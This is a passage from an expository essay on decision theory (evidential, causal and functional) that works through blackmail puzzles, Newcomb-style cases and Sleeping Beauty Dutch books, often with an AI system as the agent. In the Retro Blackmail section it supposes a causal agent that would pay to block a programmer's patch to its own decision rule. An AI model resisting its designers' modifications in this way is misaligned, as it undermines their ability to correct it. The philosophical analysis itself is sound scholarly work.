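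The homeowner can't use this defence, because the connection between her payment and the termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, not from any craving she might notice. Given that the letter has arrived, "she pays" and "she has no termites" are either both true or both false, however well she knows her own mind. Soares and Levinstein chose this case over the smoking lesion for that reason and because the smoking lesion works only if the smoker is unsure of her own desires.

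Another common repair lets the agent reconsider. Under the ratification procedure of Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, the agent supposes that it has already decided on an act and checks whether the act still looks best. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help either, because the homeowner will pay even if she already knows she is going to. The only way they find to stop her is to make her certain that she won't pay. EDT evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and she can't do this with an act to which she assigns zero probability. But then someone else has had to work out the right answer and convince her that she will choose it. As the philosopher James Joyce argued about such cases, a theory that needs this kind of help can't be considered the correct account of rational choice.

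### Managing the news

David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent manages the news when it acts to make the world look better to it without improving the world. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the problem to the way EDT handles correlations. In their simplest example, which involves no predictor, an agent can take $1 or $100. On rare occasions a cosmic ray hits its brain and makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would suggest that a cosmic ray has hit it. So it takes the $1, which confirms its belief. A causal or functional agent ignores the correlation and takes the $100.

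The evidentialist's best reply to the blackmail case is that, among agents who receive the message, those who pay lose $100 million while those who refuse lose $150 million. Evidentialists have long asked people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem "why ain'cha rich?", and they can ask refusers the same question here.

Among 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with scandals occurring at the expected rate, the message goes to 996 payers and 4 refusers. Those 4 refusers end up poorer than the 996 payers because they were going to lose $150 million anyway. The other 996 refusers never hear from the researcher and lose nothing. Payers do better among the people who get the message only because the researcher doesn't send it to refusers who have no scandal.

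An evidentialist could say that she is consistent, because in every problem she compares people who have the same evidence as she does, and here her evidence includes the message. That rule is coherent, but it weakens her case against two-boxers, who make the same kind of comparison when they point out that among people facing a full box, those who take both boxes leave with more. When both boxes are transparent, she takes both under her own rule, and so she seldom finds the million there.

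A commenter on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* offers another defence of EDT. The commenter argues that blackmail is a kind of violent attack, and that an attacker who hated causal decision theorists could make them poorer too, so losing to an attacker doesn't count against the victim's theory. This would be fair if the researcher hated evidentialists, but she only wants money and would write to anyone who was going to pay, whatever theory they followed. An evidential agent could avoid the blackmail by behaving differently, which wouldn't help against an attacker who punished people for their theory.

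### Paying to see red

A predictor who knows about the scandal and can read the agent's source code is a strange opponent, and an evidentialist might distrust any verdict that depends on one. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, replace the predictor with the agent's knowledge of himself. They agree with Lewis's charge but think that he supported it with a poor example, Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box in that problem, though it places no value on good news as such.

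In their case, Torture, kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before either happens, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each round. After heads, each flash is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%. After tails, these probabilities are reversed. John has a choice only when he sees red. He can then pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red.

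John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. If he is someone who refuses, the light is an honest signal, and his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he must be in one of two sequences:

- Red, then red. The first light was honest and the second was rigged, so the probability of torture is 90%.
- Green, then red. Both lights were honest and they cancel out, so the probability is 50%.

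He can't rule out either, so if he pays, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore better news than refusing, and if he dreads torture enough, he should pay under EDT. But the kidnappers have already tossed the coin, and the dollar buys only a less informative light. Under both causal and functional decision theory, he should keep the dollar.

It helps to count what happens to 1,000 prisoners who pay and 1,000 who refuse.

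| | Tortured | Red lights seen by the tortured | Red lights seen by the freed | Share of red lights followed by torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusers | 500 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Payers | 500 | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 45 red lights to each column. Because the freed prisoners had seen so few, the average red light becomes a slightly weaker sign of torture. But payers suffer as often as refusers and end up a dollar or two poorer, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against the evidentialist.

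Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine patient who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. No one should pay for this, and EDT doesn't recommend paying in advance, because the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But a patient who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had already paid. John is in her position, and he pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

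John's case differs from ordinary cases of avoiding information because he has no later choice that paying could affect. Suppose someone will show an evidential agent what is in Newcomb's opaque box before it chooses, unless it pays $1 to stay ignorant. The agent pays, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. That may be awkward for EDT, but paying at least prevents a later choice that the agent now expects to regret.

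The tickle defence fails here too, because the relevant evidence is whether John actually pays, not any desire he might notice beforehand. A ratification requirement would probably change the verdict, but Isaacs and Levinstein doubt that EDT should adopt one, partly because such requirements sometimes forbid every available act. For readers who think memory loss is itself irrational, they suggest giving John a twin who is sure to choose as he does.

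### What a red light tells him

The argument assumes that seeing a red light *now* tells John something about the coin. Some philosophers deny this. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, learning about one's own place in the world should change one's beliefs about the world only as much as learning the corresponding impersonal fact would. The impersonal fact here is that John sees a red light at least once. This rules out only the sequence green, green, which has a probability of 41% whether he pays or not.

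John's probability of torture is then the chance that the coin landed tails and he sees red at least once, divided by the chance that he sees red at least once:

0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 83.9%

This figure is also the same whether he pays or not. An evidentialist who accepts the thesis will therefore keep his dollar, as Isaacs and Levinstein concede.

They say that most philosophers who work on these questions reject the thesis, and they describe a case that makes it look odd. Suppose the kidnappers replace each green light with the sequence green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. John is then certain to see both colours, so the thesis implies that the flashes give him no evidence about the coin. Yet a mostly red sequence still seems to be bad news.

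Their argument works even if the thesis is true. They add a second coin, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John can no longer have the same experience twice, so seeing a dim red light rules out every world without one. All the major views about such evidence, including the Relevance Limiting Thesis, now give the same figures. His probability of torture is 90% if he refuses and about 86.7% if he pays, as in the table above. To an evidential agent, a drop of more than three percentage points in the risk of torture would be worth far more than a dollar.

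Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, had already disputed the comparison with an ostrich, because "ostrich-like" has several meanings and every standard decision theory fits some of them. He would keep the term for a theory that recommends altering one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic, which EDT doesn't do. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that it doesn't, and they don't want to argue about the word. But John has paid money to make a probability look better, which is hard to defend whatever one calls it.

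Ahmed has also answered a case by Ian Wells in which an evidentialist is sure to end up poorer than a causal decision theorist. He says the two don't face the same problem, because they have different expectations about their own later choices. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this criticism. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, rejects it and offers a case to which it wouldn't apply. His paper is part of a wider dispute about whether getting richer is the right test of a decision theory.

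### A sure loss for Sleeping Beauty

Only the person who collects John's dollar profits from his confusion. The researcher profits from the AI system partly because she knows more than it does. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes an evidential agent who is certain to lose money to a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent does.

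In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2 and "thirders" answer 1/3.

Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can bet 15 at even odds on tails, and at each awakening she can bet 10 at even odds on heads. A halfer considers every bet fair, but if she takes them all, she loses 5 however the coin lands. On heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice.

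An evidential halfer avoids exploitation by Hitchcock's bets. When she wakes, she reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice at both awakenings. Betting on heads would then gain her 10 if the coin landed heads and lose her 20 if it landed tails, so she declines. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this defence of halfers, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

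Conitzer shows that the escape depends on Beauty having the same information each time she wakes. In his version she always wakes on both days, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday, and the rooms have different colours. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers two bets:

- Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin lands "grey".
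- Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if it landed "opposite".

| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 |
| Second bet | −24, once | +9, twice |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The first bet is favourable, and everyone accepts it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3, as halfers and thirders agree. A causal agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and turns it down.

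An evidential agent reasons that black and white rooms are perfectly symmetrical, so if she accepts in this room she also accepts in the other. When the coin has landed "opposite", accepting therefore brings her 18, and she values the bet at

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts. She would do the same in a black room, so she loses 2 however the coins land.

Her mistake is to count the bets she would make in black rooms from a biased sample of them. Waking in a white room rules out the only case in which accepting in a black room loses money, where Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey. Before the experiment, she would have valued the plan "accept the second bet whenever it comes" at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. So, as with the researcher's message, an evidentialist who settles on a policy in advance and keeps to it avoids the loss.

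Beauty could also avoid it by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference. And we can add to the story that a brain scan has shown Beauty that room colour doesn't affect how she makes decisions.

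The bookmaker needs no private information. He could sleep and wake alongside Beauty, with the same loss of memory, and still know from the colour of the room which bet to offer. He could explain his whole strategy to her on Sunday, and she would still accept. His strategy therefore meets Gustafsson's condition for a fair test of rationality, while the researcher's does not because it relies on inside knowledge.

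The argument does not depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If both are evidential decision theorists, their account loses 2 for certain. Conitzer is more cautious about this version, because it is less clear that a joint loss makes either woman irrational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two rational people can both end up worse off than they needed to be. Unlike the prisoners, however, the two women want exactly the same thing.

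The argument applies only when an agent's choice is evidence about similar choices made at other times or by other people. Conitzer suggests that an evidentialist might stop treating her acts as evidence about those choices but still treat them as evidence about the rest of the world, such as lesions and predictions, though he isn't sure that such a theory would be coherent. Even if it is, she would still take the researcher's message as a reason to pay, because her payment would be evidence that there was no scandal.

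## Counterfactual and retro blackmail: a threat sent only to those who will pay

An agent that pays in Evidential Blackmail gets nothing for its money, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. Soares and Fallenstein also describe Counterfactual Blackmail, in which paying does prevent a disaster. The same researcher, who can predict the rich AI system perfectly from its source code, has now written a computer virus that would crash the stock market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours, and the system can stop it only by sending her $100 million in that time. She is very averse to risk, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

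This is blackmail in the ordinary sense, since the researcher creates the danger herself. It is also risky for her, because she gains $100 million if the system pays but loses $150 million if it doesn't. Even a researcher who didn't mind risk would need to think payment more than 60% likely for the blackmail to be worthwhile.

### Paying once the virus is out

A causal agent that discovers the virus compares only the outcomes it can still affect. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so it pays. An evidential agent pays too. The researcher can work this out from the agent's source code, so she releases the virus and collects the money. If the agent were one that would refuse, she wouldn't have released the virus and the agent would have lost nothing.

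The causal agent can see this too, if it thinks about it early enough. Suppose it learns that the researcher will steal its code next week. Any change it makes to the code today will affect what she reads, and therefore whether she releases the virus. A binding commitment to refuse would save the agent $100 million, so it would pay nearly that much to make one. But if it hasn't committed by the time the virus appears, it pays. Its goals are the same as before, but its choice can no longer affect whether she attacks.

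Policy selection removes this difference. Judged in advance, the plan to pay loses $100 million because the researcher will foresee it and attack, while the plan to refuse loses nothing because she will foresee the refusal and not attack. So the agent adopts the plan to refuse, and if it finds the virus anyway, it doesn't compare $100 million with $150 million again.

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing in this way. A policy selector can always adopt the plan "after each observation, do whatever then looks best", so it can act like an ordinary causal agent whenever that is the best plan. The causal agent can't follow every plan the policy selector can, because it abandons any plan that looks bad when it has to act. Judged from the start, the policy selector therefore never does worse and sometimes does better. Critics of refusing mostly accept this, but deny that an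 agent should still judge plans from the starting point once it knows more.

### When refusing is the better plan

Refusing costs nothing here only because the researcher never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she threatens payers with probability q1 and refusers with probability q0. On average, a payer loses q1 × $100 million and a refuser loses q0 × $150 million, so refusing is the better plan when

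q0 × 150 < q1 × 100

She must threaten refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers. In general, for a demand d and a threatened loss D, q0/q1 must be less than d/D.

For example, suppose she threatens 90% of payers and 10% of refusers, and consider 1,000 agents of each type.

| | Number she threatens | Loss to each of these | Average loss over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 900 | $100 million | $90 million |
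| Refusers | 100 | $150 million | $15 million |

The 100 refusers who receive a threat could each save $50 million by giving in, but refusing is still the better plan because the other 900 lose nothing. If the researcher can't tell payers from refusers, q0 equals q1 and a policy selector pays. A policy selector also pays a blackmailer who would make and carry out the threat whatever the victim's policy, unless that policy affects whether he becomes that sort of blackmailer.

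These probabilities have to describe the effect of the agent's policy, and past frequencies can be misleading about that. Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and that the English tend to take two. A blackmailer might likewise know only that Scots tend to pay, and so write to Scots. Payers would then get more threats than refusers, but a Scot who decided to refuse would still get a letter. For him q0 and q1 are the same, so he should pay. On the natural reading of FDT, a functional agent would agree, because the blackmailer's guess doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill's own objection is that most realistic predictors in Newcomb's problem would rely on signs like nationality, and FDT would then recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of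 taking one box was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same test to a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Suppose she always threatens payers, and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so a functional agent refuses, even with the letter in its hand and even though it knows she has made a mistake. If her error rate is 0.11%, refusers lose $1,100 on average and the agent pays. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the break-even point is 0.1%.)

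### A dollar against ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his objections. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a blackmail victim who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it became public. He can keep it secret by paying the blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The victim is also certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't earn him a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay, and that FDT tells him to refuse because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed.

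Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will refuse. Suppose he demands $1, ruin costs $1 million, and he threatens every payer. Refusing is the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. If he threatens one in a thousand, refusers lose $1,000 on average while payers lose $1, so a policy selector pays. The smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be worthwhile.

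A commenter called James made this point to Schwarz in 2022. Schwarz accepted it, but answered that one can always imagine a blackmailer accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing. Schwarz is right, but the victim would have to be extremely confident that the blackmailer is that accurate. If the victim thinks there is even a 1% chance that the blackmailer writes to everyone, then q0 is at least 1%. The plan to refuse would then cost at least $10,000 on average, so he should pay the dollar.

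Schwarz's main objection, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that this victim already faces blackmail, so it's irrelevant that refusers seldom do. As he puts it, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The victim can choose only between losing a dollar and losing everything. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an argument against someone who disagrees, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also denies that refusers clearly do better, because among people who have received the threat, payers do better. He adds that someone could punish people just for following FDT. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) makes the same point.

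### An agent with pride

Schwarz agrees that it can be useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, but he thinks we can get such an agent by changing what it wants rather than its decision theory. In his example, Stormy could threaten to expose Donald, though exposing him would hurt her too. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring them both down than give in, he will refuse even if he follows CDT. Stormy knows this, so she doesn't threaten him. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured such feelings. If he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

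Pride protects an agent from blackmail only if it is very strong. Suppose an agent's pride makes it dislike giving in to the researcher as much as losing another $60 million. Paying her $100 million would then feel like losing $160 million, so the agent would rather lose $150 million in the crash. But it would still pay any sum below $90 million, so she can ask for $89 million. To be safe from every demand, an agent must hate giving in at least as much as it hates the threatened harm, so Schwarz's victim would have to prefer ruin to the humiliation of handing over a dollar.

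If the blackmailer can't tell payers from refusers, refusing brings no benefit, so a policy selector pays. A sufficiently proud agent still refuses and suffers the full harm. Refusing isn't a mistake by the agent's own standards, but a designer who wanted it to keep its money would have done better to give it a good policy.

James objected that adjusting an agent's desires to get the right behaviour blurs the distinction between goals and strategies, and leaves no way to test a decision theory. This would be a serious problem if Schwarz were using pride to correct a wrong answer from CDT, but he thinks CDT's answer is right for a victim who cares only about the money. He uses pride to explain how refusing could benefit people without being rational for that victim.

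### Is the reader of the threat real?

A commenter called artifax defended FDT against the claim that the victim can no longer avoid being a victim. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, artifax argued, a refuser can't receive the threat, so the case in which refusing goes badly is impossible. If the blackmailer does make mistakes, that case is possible but rarer than the one in which he leaves the refuser alone. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer and that average success across a population isn't an adequate test of a decision theory.

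The other reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, is that the victim doesn't know whether he is real. The blackmailer had to predict how the victim would respond to a threat, so someone who seems to be facing one may exist only in that prediction. If he refuses, he probably does exist only there, because the blackmailer will see that threatening the real person is pointless. Schwarz said he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

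If the blackmailer predicts with a detailed simulation, the victim's doubt is more reasonable, but it can also give a causal agent a reason to refuse. Suppose an agent facing the virus thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, cares only about the real agent's money, and expects its counterpart to pay. If it pays, the real agent loses $100 million either way. If it refuses, the real agent loses $150 million if the refuser is real and nothing if the refuser is simulated, because then the researcher never releases the virus. Refusing therefore loses $75 million on average, so CDT recommends it.

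This doesn't carry over to the $1 demand. Refusing there would mean a 50% chance of ruin to save a dollar, and a causal agent that expected its counterpart to pay would pay too. It also doesn't help when the blackmailer predicts without creating a mind that could wonder whether it was real. The victim can then be sure he is real, and a defender of refusing has to justify it on other grounds.

### The bomb in the left box

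MacAskill turns Schwarz's objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of the outcome of each of its acts to choose the act with the highest utility. Refusing violates this principle once the agent knows that it will lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing. In MacAskill's example, Bomb, violating the principle has much worse consequences.

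A man must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated his choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected him to take the right one. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she had expected him to take the right box. He is the last person in the universe, so his choice can't affect his reputation or anyone's later predictions. FDT tells him to take the left box, because if his decision procedure told him to take it, she would almost certainly have foreseen that and left the bomb out.

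Bomb has the same structure as the blackmail cases, with $100 as the demand, death as the threatened harm, and the left box as refusal. Taking the left box is the better plan only if the man values his life at less than $100 × 10^24, or $10^26, which is about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Someone who wouldn't accept any added risk of death for any sum of money should take the right box under policy selection too.

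Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, defends taking the left box. He argues that we should judge a plan by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes the left box will be safe and keep his $100. Demski compares a person who rejects the plan after seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses an excellent bet and then says it was irrational to make. He also thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without explaining how agents come to face it, since that is where the probabilities come from.

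But the gambler has already lost his stake, while the man with the boxes can still save his life for $100. MacAskill could agree that the plan was an excellent bet and still ask why the man should carry it out once he knows it has failed. Demski's standard implies that he should, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will reject that standard for the same reason.

MacAskill also offers a simpler case against judging by earlier probabilities. Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs avocado was the better choice, but she should obviously have the hummus. Demski replied that this misdescribes policy selection. She could plan to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like, and even by her earlier beliefs this is better than eating avocado regardless. A policy selector uses what it learns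 to decide which part of its plan to carry out, and departs from ordinary practice only when someone has predicted its response.

Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated man saw. If the simulated man saw no bomb, the real man can plan to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when it isn't. If the simulated man did see a bomb, the real man can't tell which of the two he is. If he cares only about himself, whether he is real or simulated, his choice matters to him only if he is real, because the simulation ends when he chooses. If he is real, the left box will kill him, so he takes the right one. Dai's version of policy selection can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't indicate which person in them is "me". Someone replied in the thread that even this man, before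 he opened his eyes, would have wanted to bind himself to take the left box.

### Right acts and useful commitments

MacAskill instead proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately by their causal effects. On this view, paying is the right act once the threat has arrived, but a disposition to refuse may still be the right one to have, provided blackmailers can detect it. An agent with that disposition would then act wrongly by refusing, and MacAskill sees no contradiction in this.

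*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) also allows that refusing may be irrational as an act, but recommends becoming someone who refuses, by making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. People who did this would refuse blackmail even if they hadn't foreseen the particular threat, out of something like loyalty to their past selves. Ordinary resolutions work in a similar way, as when someone gets up early because he told himself to the night before. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment in a case like Bomb is an empirical question.

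This approach narrows the disagreement. Causal and functional decision theorists can agree that it is good to be a refuser, and that a refuser who receives the threat would lose less by giving in. The remaining dispute is partly about which of these facts makes an act rational. But a causal decision theorist values a commitment only for what it causes, and a commitment can't affect a prediction based on what the agent was like before making it.

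### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to exploit this weakness. The virus, the damage and the demand are the same as before, but the researcher now has the agent's *original* source code. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself after she obtains the code and before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and takes it into account in her prediction.

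The agent would do best to be the kind that uses this chance to become a refuser, because the researcher could work that out from the original code and would leave it alone. But a causal agent declines the chance. It reasons that she is studying an old copy, and that nothing it does to itself now can change that copy or what she concludes from it. If she concludes that it will refuse, she won't attack, so it doesn't need the change. If she concludes that it will pay, she will release the virus, and the change would make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

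If a programmer were about to install a patch that would make a causal agent refuse blackmail, the agent would even pay to block it. Let r be the agent's probability that the researcher's copy of it, given the same opportunity, will block the patch. The agent then expects the researcher to release the virus with probability r. If she releases it, having the patch would cost the agent an extra $50 million, so the agent will pay up to r × $50 million to block the patch. Soares and Fallenstein note that r can consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million. It would then pay the researcher $100 million and lose $149 million in total, while an agent that accepted the patch would have lost nothing.

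Rewriting itself before the theft wouldn't help a causal agent either. In Counterfactual Blackmail, it could change the code the researcher was going to steal. Here she studies the code the agent started with, and none of the agent's choices can causally affect that code.

### Why a causal agent does not repair itself

This answers the objection that designers of an intelligent machine need not worry about decision theory, because a machine that could rewrite itself would have every reason to correct a bad decision rule. Soares and Fallenstein reply that a causal agent will correct only part of the problem, and they illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

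A causal agent that can change itself before it is copied will become one that cooperates with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If its first chance to change comes after the copying, it sees no benefit, because changing itself can't cause the copy to change. Both keep the old rule, and each gets 1. The agent's goals and the game are the same in both cases, but after the copying it can cause fewer things.

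In general, a causal agent that can rewrite itself will become one that follows whichever plan has the best causal effects from that moment on. Writers on LessWrong call the result "Son-of-CDT". It does well when the prediction or copying happens after the change, but as badly as before when it happened earlier, so anyone who kept the original code can still exploit it. A functional agent would not choose to change this way. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, if it switched to CDT whenever it received a threat, blackmailers would foresee the switch and threaten it more often.

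Retro Blackmail is a much smaller risk for people than for programs. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* notes that nobody has modelled people's earlier selves accurately enough for the risk to matter. Such a model would have to distinguish someone who would later commit to refusing from a very similar person who would adopt FDT. With a program, someone can keep an exact copy of the original code and study it.

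Choosing a policy by its causal effects doesn't solve the problem either. Let p be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The plan to pay has an expected loss of p × $100 million, and the plan to refuse has an expected loss of p × $150 million. In Counterfactual Blackmail, p depends on the plan, because the plan affects the code the researcher will steal. In Retro Blackmail, the plan has no effect on the code the researcher is studying, so p is the same for both plans, and paying is better for any p above zero.

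### Choosing what an algorithm outputs

An agent refuses in Retro Blackmail only if it treats the copy's decision as varying with its own, as a functional agent does. Such an agent rewrites itself as a refuser because the copy, which runs the same algorithm, will then do so too, and the researcher will see this and never release the virus. If the agent stayed as it was, the copy would remain a payer and she would attack.

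A supposition like this, about what would be true if an algorithm had a particular output, is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at the idea independently. Soares and Levinstein (Journal of Philosophy, 2020) call the connection between a decision procedure and the things that implement it "subjunctive dependence."

The hard part is saying exactly what follows from such a supposition. Soares and Fallenstein consider two approaches. One uses a graph of what depends on what, like the one in FDT, but someone has to supply the graph. It would have to include every copy of the algorithm, even if the copy is in another programming language or its author has disguised it. It would also have to include the many things that depend on the algorithm without being copies of it, and show correctly how they depend on it. For example, an opponent might do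 what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or rely on a rough model of the agent.

The other approach is to search for mathematical proofs. The environment is a program, E, which calculates how well the agent does. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the possible policies. It stops at the first policy for which it can prove "if the agent's algorithm outputs this policy, then E gives this outcome". It doesn't have to look for copies of the agent, because any proof must take them into account.

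Soares and Fallenstein apply this to Retro Blackmail but leave out the agent's chance to rewrite itself. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150.

1. The procedure starts with 0 and tries "pay". An agent that pays gets the threat and loses $100 million, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0.
2. It then tries "refuse". If the algorithm outputs "refuse", so does the copy that the researcher is studying, and she doesn't release the virus. The procedure finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it chooses to refuse.

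No real computer could run this procedure, since it would have to determine whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein can accept that, because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical program. But the definition has other faults, including that it requires proof that a policy leads to a particular outcome. In an uncertain world, such a proof may not exist.

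The procedure can also give absurd results when it evaluates a simple program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and that "high", "medium" and "low" would earn 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In standard logic a false statement implies every statement, so one can also prove "if the program outputs 'medium', it earns 3". The procedure may therefore conclude that "medium" is the best choice. This mistake doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it would conclude that the policy led to the best outcome and choose it, which would contradict the proof. But it's still unclear what it means to suppose that a program does something it provably doesn't do.

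Even an agent that finds every proof it needs can lose to a simpler opponent. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human writes 9 because he knows that the agent can predict his choice. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Its skill at prediction cost it money because the human could rely on it to adjust.

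### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

What a given algorithm outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact. So an agent that supposes its algorithm has some output other than its actual one is supposing something mathematically false. Schwarz doubts that such a supposition can be made to work, and he has three worries about it.

The first problem is the same one that produced the wrong answer about "medium". Mathematicians do reason from false assumptions, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction. But they accept everything that follows from the assumption, and every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this reasoning, if FDT recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

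The second concerns probability. An agent that supposes a falsehood about its algorithm must presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, or it couldn't calculate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that the supposition is false. The agent would then be certain of some facts but not of what they entail, which violates the ordinary rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which supports CDT, can also support FDT. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities obey these rules.

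The third is about whether an agent that supposes FDT gives a different answer to this problem should also suppose that FDT gives different answers to other problems. If so, the agent might refuse one demand because of the benefits of doing something else in an unrelated case.

Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent that refuses. Such agents are possible, so this supposition isn't mathematically false. It might even be enough for Retro Blackmail, since a different kind of agent would presumably have had different original code. But the agent would still need a rule for how much else to change, and especially for which predictors would have noticed the difference.

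MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means what it means to us, this calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators do exactly the same thing. Nothing inside either machine determines which description is right. Whether the researcher's copy runs the agent's algorithm may also depend on how we choose to interpret it, and so would the recommendation to refuse.

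Demski concedes that this is a grave problem for FDT. He says it would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, then asking what would have happened if an agent had acted differently is also asking about a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that a deterministic causal agent has to imagine itself doing things it can't do. Schwarz denies this, saying that when a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she imagines an ordinary possible situation in which her decision process led her to do so.

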